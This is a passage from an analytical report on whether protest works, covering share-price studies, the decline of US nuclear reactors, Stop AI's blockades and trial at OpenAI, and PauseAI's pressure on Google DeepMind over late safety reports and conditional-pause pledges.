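Protest can also affect a company through its investors. Two researchers tested this using 342 protests against US companies that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. The protests covered 45 issues, and 38 of the protests were about nuclear dangers.

The researchers used the 239 days before the period they were testing to work out how each company's shares normally moved with the stock market. They then subtracted the expected change from the actual one to get each day's abnormal return. If a share normally matches the market, but rises by 0.5 per cent on a day when the market rises by 1 per cent, its abnormal return that day is −0.5 per cent. Adding up these daily figures gives the total abnormal change around a protest.

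| Days included | Average change, all 342 protests | Average change, 274 protests with no other major company news |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days before to 5 days after | −1.03% | −0.40% |
| 5 days before to 5 days after | −0.49% | −0.24% |
| The day before and the day itself | −0.27% | −0.30% |

They started counting 20 days before each protest because news of it often gets out early. But a longer period leaves more time for other events to affect the share price. Removing the companies that had announced layoffs, lawsuits, earnings or other major news reduced the fall over the longest period by more than half but hardly changed the two-day fall, so about 0.3 per cent is probably the better estimate of a protest's immediate effect. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $30 million. Shareholders bear the loss, and the company pays nothing unless it needs to sell new shares.

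Even these smaller falls are uncertain. In the 274 cases without other news, only the 11-day result is clearly statistically significant, and the other two narrowly miss the usual threshold. The researchers also did not study whether prices later recovered.

They next looked at which protests came with larger falls, using 255 of them.

- Protests about workers came with falls about 4 percentage points larger than other protests, and protests about consumer issues with falls about 5.5 points larger.
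- Each extra paragraph in the New York Times went with a further fall of 0.1 points. The median article had eight paragraphs.
- Companies that had received a lot of press coverage over the previous year suffered smaller falls.
- Crowd size, the number of organisations involved and the presence of a boycott had no statistically significant effect.

The results on coverage resemble those for reactors. Investors may learn something new from a long report about a protest, but they learn less if they have already read a lot about the company.

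The study did not show that larger crowds or boycotts matter to investors, but it had too little data to show that they don't. The average protest had only about 90 people, so there were few large ones to learn from. The best estimate was that another 1,000 protesters went with a further fall of 1.5 points, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Only 7 per cent of the protests involved a boycott. The boycott of Shell worked by cutting sales, whatever its effect on the share price.

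Protests about the environment had no clear effect on share prices either. Investors seem to react more when a protest suggests trouble with a company's workers or customers. By that logic, a warning that AI could escape human control might worry investors less than a dispute with engineers. The method also only works for publicly traded companies, and Anthropic was not one when campaigners first came to its offices.

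### Reverse causation and selection

When a study finds that protests and reactor cancellations occur together, the cancellations may have caused the protests. This is called reverse causation, and it could happen if, for example, the cancellation of one reactor encouraged people to protest against the next.

Piazza and Perretti (2019), in *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism*, used yearly records from 1960 to 1995 for 2,025 US counties within 100 miles of a planned reactor. Each cancelled reactor nearby was associated with 27 per cent more antinuclear protests in later years, and each completed one with 14 per cent fewer. Completed reactors were also associated with 2.3 per cent more protests about other causes, possibly because some defeated campaigners had moved on to them.

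Their explanation is that a victory attracts supporters and encourages bigger goals, while a defeat makes people doubt that protest works. They cite the Montague activists who went on to help found the Clamshell Alliance. If this is common, protests and cancelled reactors would appear close together on a map even if no protest had ever stopped a reactor.

The percentages describe changes in how often antinuclear protests occurred, and these protests were very rare. The data include 341 protests across 58,734 yearly county records, a rate of less than one reported protest per county every 170 years. A 27 per cent increase on that rate is small in absolute terms, although protests were much more common around large cities.

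Regulation can encourage campaigning too. *Climate Regulation and Civil Society Activism* (Limardi, Loper and Volle, 2025) found that campaigning rose after countries adopted climate rules and stayed higher. It had not been rising before the rules, which makes it less likely that the campaigns produced them. Comparing only the number of campaigns and rules in each country might suggest that they had. The increase in campaigning was larger where governments were weaker at enforcing the law, which suggests that campaigners were partly doing the enforcing themselves.

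Selection is a different problem, because protesters choose their targets. The share-price researchers found that protesters tended to choose large companies that were performing poorly, whose shares might have fallen anyway. When they adjusted for company size, cash flow and earlier protests, their results barely changed. But no such adjustment can account for what the protesters knew and the researchers did not, such as a rumour that a company was about to give in.

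Companies also choose sites partly to avoid protest, which makes protest look less effective than it was. According to Piazza and Perretti, Pacific Gas and Electric gave up a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, in 1964 after six years of local opposition. It then dropped a plan to build at Nipomo Dunes because it feared similar opposition. It promised the Sierra Club, a conservation group, not to build there, and in return the club supported a plant at Diablo Canyon. The decision to drop Nipomo Dunes was probably a real success for protest, but it would be easy to miss in a count of protests at that site. Diablo Canyon, where the company had already divided its opponents, counts as a failure.

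The studies of reactors and share prices also use the same archive of protests, which researchers compiled by reading every daily issue of the New York Times. Piazza and Perretti compared it with articles from about 1,400 local newspapers and found that reports of nuclear protests rose and fell at almost the same times. This suggests that the archive's dates are reliable, but it does not show that the Times was as likely to report a small protest in Oklahoma as one in Manhattan.

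### Other causes of the US nuclear decline

Piazza and Perretti counted 237 reactors that US utilities planned from 1953 onwards, 108 of which were cancelled. Protest was one of many possible causes. Electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, construction costs and inflation rose, regulators tightened safety rules, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl frightened the public.

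The timing suggests that protest was not the main cause of the decline in plans for new reactors. Those plans peaked in the early 1970s and then fell quickly, whereas antinuclear protests became common only after 1975 and peaked in 1979, so mass protest cannot have started the decline. It could still have influenced later decisions about reactors that utilities had ordered but not finished. Opponents had also been using hearings and lawsuits for years before the large occupations.

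Piazza argues that national causes cannot explain why utilities cancelled some reactors and finished others. In the 1980s, after Three Mile Island, they cancelled 39 and completed 67. This is a fair objection to blaming the accident alone, but national changes do not affect every project equally. High interest rates most hurt companies that still have to borrow most of the money, and slow growth in demand most hurts those that already have spare power plants.

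Piazza found that utilities were less likely to cancel a reactor the longer ago it had been approved, which suggests that progress on a project mattered. Piazza doubts that money already spent explains much, arguing that it did not vary greatly between projects. But the amounts already spent at Wyhl and Seabrook differed enormously.

The causes also multiplied one another, so nobody can give each a fixed share of the blame. Suppose a utility owes $2 billion on an unfinished reactor and a lawsuit by opponents delays it for a year. The delay costs $100 million at 5 per cent interest and $300 million at 15 per cent. The extra $200 million results from both the delay, which the opponents caused, and the higher interest rate, which the lenders set. Safety rules, each of which could add to the cost of building, are just as hard to classify because campaigners pushed for some and accidents prompted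 others.

French campaigners also protested against nuclear power, but they failed to stop the national programme, and in 2017 nuclear plants produced 72 per cent of the country's electricity. Piazza and Perretti point out that countries such as France had centralised licensing and state-backed finance, while American opponents could use public hearings and several competing authorities to obstruct a private company. The comparison shows that a determined movement was not enough by itself, but not whether hearings or private finance made the bigger difference in the United States, because France differed on both.

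The American nuclear industry probably shrank mostly because of rising costs and weak demand. Protesters and litigants are more likely to have influenced which reactors utilities abandoned and how long the others took to finish, particularly when a project was at an early stage or they had a state government's support.

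## OpenAI: blocked doors and criminal trials

Stop AI has come close to using the Seabrook occupiers' methods on an AI company. Its members sat in front of OpenAI's doors in San Francisco and refused to move when police told them to. They hoped to stop the company's work and, once charged, to make a jury consider whether AI could kill everyone.

### A small group with a very large demand

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Kirchner, who was in his twenties, had worked as an electrical engineering technician and studied neuroscience before moving from Seattle. Reichstadter, who was in his forties, had left two teenage children in Miami and was a much more experienced protester. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) recounts that in 2022 he went on hunger strike for two weeks over climate change. Two months later he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington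 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and said in a video from the bridge that "civil resistance works."

Both men had been involved in PauseAI until the split over illegal protest. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate US organisation, told Goldman, "I kicked them out" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

Stop AI wants a "permanent global ban" on developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, according to KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025). OpenAI could not grant that by itself. It could promise a conditional pause, but it has little to offer people who think, as Kirchner told one protest, that a company building something it admits could kill everyone should not exist.

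The group was mostly a few people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. According to Stop AI, they blocked the road outside OpenAI's Third Street offices on 12 September 2024, then the entrance to its Florida Street office on 24 September and 21 October. Prosecutors charged Kirchner and Reichstadter, and a court set their trial for January 2025. The trial did not start then, and the two men kept protesting.

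### The locked door on Third Street

On 22 February 2025 Stop AI returned to OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group would lock the doors. Reichstadter said they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, then padlocked a steel chain through the handles of the front door. Several people sat down in front of the door.

One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years and had protested against nuclear weapons long before she protested against AI. She later said that she and the other defendants believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years".

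OpenAI called the emergency number and asked police to remove the protesters. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused. Police gave them citations, or formal notices of the charges, and cut the chain. This account comes from *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business after Chaining Doors* (2026), a San Francisco District Attorney's press release summarising the evidence at Kaufmyn's trial.

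Clamshell had accepted a similar offer to hold a lawful rally in 1978. Stop AI's members turned theirs down because they had come to obstruct. But there was very little to obstruct because it was a Saturday and OpenAI's offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*.

### Trying to get Altman into court

Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn readily admitted blocking the company's doors. They wanted a trial because it would publicise their cause, much as Sam Lovejoy had used his trial over the toppled tower in Massachusetts to argue about nuclear power.

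Their best-known attempt at this came in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. A member of the defence team walked up and served Altman with a subpoena ordering him to testify. Reichstadter said Altman had received it because of the blockades and would have to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity".

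Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November a judge left the decision to the trial judge, and in December the court quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The stunt made national news, but it did not get Altman to answer questions under oath. Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue the subpoena when her trial opened in 2026.

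By then Kaufmyn was the only one of the three on trial. Kirchner had failed to appear at the November hearing, and the judge had issued a warrant for his arrest. Reichstadter went back to OpenAI's headquarters on 4 December, apparently in breach of a court order to stay away, and police took him to the county jail. He was free again by the time Kaufmyn's trial began and spoke at her press conference outside City Hall. About 20 members of the group and one news outlet attended.

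### The necessity defence

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime if the defendant committed it to prevent a greater harm. The textbook case is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. In California, the defendant has to prove that all of the following are more likely true than not:

- The defendant acted in an emergency to prevent serious harm.
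- There was no adequate legal alternative.
- The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
- The defendant believed that the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed it too.
- The defendant had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

Kaufmyn had a respectable case that her fear was reasonable. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 20 per cent, and Altman once described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert for the defence.

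The other conditions were harder to meet. A catastrophe that might come within three years is less imminent than a blizzard. Kaufmyn also had legal alternatives, including the one the police had offered her a few feet away. Even a juror who accepted all of Russell's testimony could reasonably doubt that locking an empty office on a Saturday would prevent human extinction.

Judges often stop juries from considering the necessity defence. KQED reports that a California court barred it in the trial of Zoe Rosenberg, an animal-rights activist prosecuted over a protest at a poultry company. But in May 2026, shortly before Kaufmyn's conviction, an appeal court overturned two of the three convictions of another activist, Wayne Hsiung, over protests at two farms. According to Hoodline (2026), the appeal judges found that the trial judge had wrongly excluded evidence that could have supported the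 defence. Hsiung could at least point to particular animals on the farms he entered, whereas the harm Kaufmyn feared had not happened yet.

It is unclear whether the judge in her case, Michael Begert, formally told the jury to consider necessity. But he did let Russell testify, and the dangers of AI would have had little bearing on a question of trespass alone. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) reports that the jurors were not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law. So they probably heard at least part of the necessity argument and rejected it.

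One jury's verdict does not bind the next court, so an acquittal would not have left supporters free to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances, though some had hoped it would.

### The verdict and the sentence

On 9 June 2026 the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, announced that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. The last offence also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after police tell them to leave, and there had been no riot in the ordinary sense.

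Mishaan said Begert then dismissed the first charge because of free speech concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. If Mishaan was right, three convictions remained, though news reports in August still listed all four or mentioned the dismissed one.

Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and expected about 30 days. Begert sentenced her to 14. Because California credits prisoners with two days for each day they spend in jail, she would serve about seven, starting on 14 August. That is roughly half as long as New Hampshire held many of the Seabrook protesters who refused bail in 1977. She also had to pay fines or do 128 hours of community service instead, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

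*AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, a Democracy Now! interview with her by telephone from the jail, says she is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against the development of AI. That is true only of people serving a sentence, because the same county had held Reichstadter without bail the previous December while he awaited trial.

### A security alert and a firebomb

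On 21 November 2025, the day Kirchner missed his hearing, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that he was threatening to go to several of the company's San Francisco offices to "murder people". Stop AI said the next day that he had assaulted a member and that it feared he might get a weapon and use it on employees of AI companies. The member was Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. During their argument, Kirchner had reportedly suggested that the group abandon nonviolence. Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI and then disappeared. Nobody in the group had seen him by the time of Kaufmyn's trial.

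On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, is also alleged to have gone to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn down the building.

Moreno-Gama had posted on both protest groups' forums, but both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him over two years on its public chat server and said none contained an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had joined its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, received a firm yes and stopped posting. That exchange took place months before the attack.

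Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longstanding critic of both groups, told Goldman that they shared the responsibility. She argued that if prominent people keep saying extinction is imminent, some young and anxious follower will eventually take extreme action, though she did not accuse Elmore of advocating violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it was wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warned that ignoring their concerns could push people at the margins towards violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent protest gives frightened people something else to do.

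Any of them could be right in general, but the known facts about Moreno-Gama do not show which one applies to him. His posts show that he read and talked to people who feared AI, but not that the groups gave him the idea or that he would have been less dangerous without them. There is also no evidence linking him to Kirchner. The November alert is more awkward for Stop AI, because the man police were looking for was a founder who had led its blockades.

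The attack harmed both groups anyway. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and spent much of the week answering questions about the firebomb. Sizemore said that some Stop AI members had become anxious about the association. The group announced that it had removed both founders in 2025, although Gazetteer SF still described Reichstadter as affiliated with it when Kaufmyn went on trial.

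### What the blockades stopped

The 2024 blockades took place on weekdays, so they may have kept some employees out for a while. A very successful blockade that shut out 1,000 people for two hours would have prevented 2,000 hours of work, about what one full-time employee does in a year, assuming none of them worked elsewhere. Any training run would have continued. The February 2025 blockade disrupted even less work because the building was closed.

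Students went further on 10 August 2026 and got inside OpenAI's Washington office, which *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes as its lobbying office. Police removed 13 of them after two hours. An office like that is a more sensible place to obstruct because most of the work there is talking to officials, but this obstruction was brief.

There is no sign that OpenAI made any concession to Stop AI. Sixteen days after the door-chaining, the mayor of San Francisco spoke at the opening of the company's new headquarters. OpenAI did not respond when KQED asked about the prosecutions. It did not need to because, as in New Hampshire, the police and prosecutors dealt with the protesters and the public paid for the trial and jail.

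As Reichstadter said, the blockades had "gotten attention around the world", and Kaufmyn's jail term made news as far away as Israel. But much of the coverage also came from the subpoena and Kirchner's disappearance, and the coverage did not bring in many recruits. Gazetteer SF found the group still struggling to gain support in San Francisco, even as public anger about data centres grew. Stop AI had also lost both of its founders as a result of the campaign, if its own account is right. A court had ordered its best-known remaining organiser to keep away from the doors she had blocked.

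Kaufmyn said the group had begun turning to City Hall before that order. "They're the ones that need to stop those companies," she said of the city's legislators. She was especially hopeful about Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, whom she knew from City College.

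## Google DeepMind: a late safety report and a letter from parliamentarians

In 2025 PauseAI's British branch asked Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, to keep a promise to be open about how it tests its models for dangerous abilities. Unlike Stop AI's demand of OpenAI, this was something the company could grant, and outsiders could check whether it did.

### What Google promised in Seoul

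The promise dates from 21 May 2024, when Britain and South Korea were hosting an AI safety summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). The commitments were voluntary, and no regulator enforced them.

The document has eight numbered paragraphs. Four matter most here:

- Paragraph I: assess a model's risks before deploying it, and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
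- Paragraph IV: do not develop or deploy a model at all if its risks cannot be kept below limits set in advance.
- Paragraph VII: be open with the public about all this, except where openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
- Paragraph VIII: explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

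The companies also promised to report publicly what their models could and could not do, but the text set no deadline for reports on individual models. Its only deadline was for a safety framework, a general account of how a company would handle severe risks, which each company had to publish before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Google had released its first framework four days before the Seoul announcement.

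Google had made similar pledges before. In July 2023 it agreed at the White House to publish a report, including safety evaluations, on every major new public model (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). That October it accepted a G7 code of conduct with a reporting clause.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late paperwork

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
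| 25 March | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, with no safety report |
| 2 April | Told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | Published a short model card |
| 28 April | Added a 17-page document with details of specific tests |
| June | Published a longer technical report |

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model and its testing. The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared 22 days after the model's release, and sources differ on whether it was six or eight pages long. Details of the tests followed 12 days later and, according to TIME, showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

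Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the model had no card because the release was experimental, and that the company had already run safety tests. But a few days earlier, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the first card "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its tests before the release (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". After the additions, its documents were about average or better. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compared seven companies that July, rated Google's detail on biological and chemical risks as moderate,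 below Anthropic's. DeepSeek had published nothing on these risks.

Google was slower to explain who else had tested the model. In April, Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had examined the model. The 28 April update mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming any.

### A mock trial and 60 signatures

On 30 June 2025, PauseAI held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its office in King's Cross. The protest's message, according to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*, was "Stick to your commitments." Two years earlier, Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, and one other person had protested in the same neighbourhood by themselves. This time PauseAI expected more than 100 people, and afterwards it called the protest its biggest yet.

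Besides talking about model cards, the protesters warned of human extinction and lost jobs, according to Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, a report for the Islington Tribune. One man, who had flown in from Philadelphia, wanted AI companies to face the same regulation as a meat packer or a hairdresser. Google DeepMind replied that it would "continue to evolve" its testing and reporting, without making a specific commitment.

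PauseAI says Google published the first card "under pressure". If so, the pressure came from journalists and policy experts, because Google had published every document in the table before the protesters arrived. Before Fortune's first article appeared, Google had also told the magazine that a card was coming.

PauseAI volunteers also emailed their members of Parliament, asking them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The group released it on 29 August with the names of 60 parliamentarians, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne and the Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft. The letter made the same three demands as the protest:

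1. Treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
2. Publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models.
3. State for each model which government agencies and independent groups are testing it, and when.

The number of signatories to PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) has since grown to 63, from more than ten parties. Only 14 sit in the 650-member House of Commons, while 22 sit in the House of Lords and 27 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. None of them could order Google to publish anything. The letter was mainly a way to embarrass the company, though the signatories might later support a law.

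Elon Musk's company xAI was a worse offender than Google. It had released Grok 4 in July and had still not published a safety report for it. Miller told TIME that PauseAI had chosen Google because it was close by.

Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This was a small but real concession. The letter most likely prompted Google to answer, for one model, a question it had avoided since April. But Google also said that the institute had received the model only after its public release, which created a new problem for the company.

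### Whether Google broke a promise

*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI's background paper for the letter, argued that the late report violated the spirit of paragraph I and that Google's silence about government testing explicitly violated paragraph VIII.

The first accusation is weak on a literal reading of the text. Paragraph I requires a company to assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had done so. The promise to report publicly has no deadline, so a report after 22 days, or even 90, does not clearly break it. Companies need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The text mentions "home governments" among the possible evaluators, but defines them by where a company has its headquarters. Google is headquartered in the United States, so it had not specifically promised the British institute anything.

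Most people would take a promise to report on a model's risks to mean that the report will come out by the time the public can use the model, since it is much less useful afterwards. If Google had wanted an extra month, it could have said so when it signed. Calling the model experimental is also a weak defence, because anyone with an internet connection could use it.

The second accusation is better founded. Paragraph VIII sets no deadline and does not require a company to name its testers. But a company that declines to say whether a government has tested its model is plainly not explaining how governments are involved, and Google took five months to say. Its best defence would be paragraph VII's exception for risk and commercial secrets, but it is hard to see what secret its eventual answer revealed.

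Some people who work on AI safety disliked the demand for a report on release day. They thought it would lead staff to rush the tests, and that a deadline a month later might produce better ones. They also argued that much of the danger comes from models that a company uses internally before release, which the letter did not address. PauseAI's supporters answered that Google had made its promise about releases, and that letting the company break it would weaken every later promise.

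### Reports on the next models

Google reported sooner on its next models. It released the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, on 1 August 2025, the day subscribers got the model. That was a month after the protest but four weeks before the letter.

Gemini 3 Pro followed on 18 November. Google published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) the same day and a much fuller safety report that month. The fuller report, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), gives results for five kinds of risk. In cybersecurity, for example, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of tests but none of the 13 in a newer set. These results triggered an internal alert, but Google judged that the model had not reached the level at which it could cause additional severe harm.

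Independent groups had also tested "a similar earlier version" of the model with methods they chose themselves. The group that looked at chemical and biological weapons found that the model might save trained users time but gave little help to less trained ones. Google did not name these testers when it reported their findings. On 11 December, it named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of Gemini 3 in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), which announced a wider research agreement with the institute. The announcement said that the institute had tested Google's most capable models since November 2023, but not whether it had received Gemini 3 before the public did.

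The improvement was uneven. In February 2026, Google published a card for Gemini 3.1 Pro that summarised its tests of severe risks without giving the details, as Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. On 30 September 2026, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners and withheld it from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google reported far more about this model in its October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long and has sections on independent testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation.

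Google now usually publishes something at or near release, and it sometimes names some of its testers. It has not given the dates of their tests for each model, which the letter's third demand required, and there is no sign that it has adopted PauseAI's definition of deployment or set a timetable of its own.

### What the law required by then

No law required a public safety report when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two sets of rules have since changed that.

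The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Companies whose models could cause what the act calls systemic risk must evaluate the models and reduce that risk. Google signed the accompanying code of practice, under which a company normally sends regulators a report on a model before putting it on the European market, and uses independent evaluators unless an exception applies. Most of this information goes to regulators, and the public gets a summary only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Models already on the market, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission could not fine their makers under the act until August 2026.

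California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, comes much closer to PauseAI's demands. Since 1 January 2026, a large developer has had to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. In the report, the developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require outside testing, nor does it require developers to name the testers. It counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless that access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a developer could no longer excuse a missing report by calling a mass release "experimental". The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

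| Model | Public report required at release? | What Google published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | No | First card after 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | No | Card on the day |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Not generally; EU rules mainly required a report to regulators | Card on the day, full report that month |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Yes, in California | Card with a short summary of the tests |
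| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | Yes, in California | Report of more than 90 pages |

If protest affected Google's reporting, the effect should therefore show in the second half of 2025, when the company published more than the law required. Protest may have contributed, but there are other explanations. Journalists had been criticising Google since April, and Deep Think's card came out before the letter. By the time of Gemini 3 Pro, Google was preparing reports for European regulators anyway, and its public report refers to "systemic risk", the term used in the EU act. California's law was also six weeks from taking effect.

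From January 2026, California's law is enough to explain why a company would publish a safety report when it releases a model. PauseAI can hardly take credit for that law, since legislators were already working on it before the letter. The companies' voluntary promises probably mattered more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that twelve companies published safety frameworks after Seoul and that new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into reporting requirements. By objecting publicly when Google was late, PauseAI may have helped keep the promises from lapsing before legislators could use them, though nobody has measured this.

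### The London march and the British government

PauseAI's next big protest in London was a march on 28 February 2026. The protesters had a much larger aim this time, asking chief executives to support a pause in developing advanced AI. It followed a hunger strike by two campaigners outside Google DeepMind in September 2025. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with harm from existing AI products, and other grassroots organisations. The marchers heard from people affected by AI systems and ended with a discussion modelled on a citizens' assembly.

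The organisers called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI. The wider coalition seems to have brought in new people. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that the people its reporter asked had not been following that week's biggest AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. But Google could not meet the new demand by publishing a document, and no concession from the company can be traced to the march.

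The marchers' complaint that Britain had not legislated was still true at the end of the year. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government was reportedly delaying AI regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration.

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a stronger statement than Kyle had, urging countries to agree that people must always control AI in a speech the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British AI bill, but Burnham wants international principles first, Business Quarter reported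 in December. Google's promises in Seoul also included disclosure and outside checks. Unless the compact sets dates for them, a company that publishes late could again reply that it has missed no deadline.

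## Hunger strikes, marches for a conditional pause, and Anthropic's stock-market listing

In a letter to Demis Hassabis, PauseAI asked Google to publish some documents sooner. Three days after the letter's release, a campaigner in San Francisco began a hunger strike and asked Anthropic to stop developing advanced AI altogether. Other campaigners soon settled on a demand between the two, that each company promise to stop if all the others did.

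### Fasting outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, put a folding chair outside Anthropic's offices on Howard Street and began a hunger strike, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He gave a security guard a letter asking Dario Amodei for a meeting and said he would continue until he got one. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to negotiate an international halt. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

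On 5 September Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher who now made films about the subject, began a second fast outside Google DeepMind in London. Denys Sheremet, who had dropped out of a master's degree in AI, came from Amsterdam to join him two days later. Trazzi stopped on 11 September after fainting, on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet and Reichstadter were still fasting that weekend, nearly two weeks after Reichstadter began.

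Anthropic had not replied publicly. In London, several researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta stopped to talk, but many more walked past looking at the ground, according to *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* (Waite, 2025). Trazzi said a close colleague of Hassabis had passed his open letter on.

A hunger strike pressures a company without blocking its doors or costing it sales. The pressure falls on people who would be ashamed to let someone starve outside their office, and on those who might start to wonder whether the striker has a point. Reichstadter seems to have had the staff in mind as much as Amodei. He told Sheremet the story of Sodom, which God would have spared for the sake of ten righteous people, and said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

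Some people who shared the strikers' fears disliked hunger strikes as a method. They thought a hunger strike makes anyone who refuses the demand look like a villain, and that this was a poor way to treat an executive whose cooperation you want.

Trazzi's demand was much smaller than Reichstadter's. He asked Hassabis to say publicly that Google DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if every other major AI company in the West and China did the same. He told Waite he had looked for something that would make the world better but that Hassabis "might actually do" within a couple of weeks.

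Hassabis came close to doing so four months later. On 20 January 2026 he gave an interview to Bloomberg's Emily Chang at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Stop The AI Race (2026), the group Trazzi went on to lead, reports that Hassabis said at Davos he would be open to a conditional pause, which it describes as the main request of its London protest. That same week, Amodei said he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race.

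The strike may have made journalists more likely to raise the subject, but Hassabis was already sympathetic. In 2023 he had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the Bloomberg interview he also said he wanted an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, to manage the last steps towards human-level AI. He admitted that "international cooperation is a little bit tricky at the moment," according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026).

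### How a conditional promise is supposed to work

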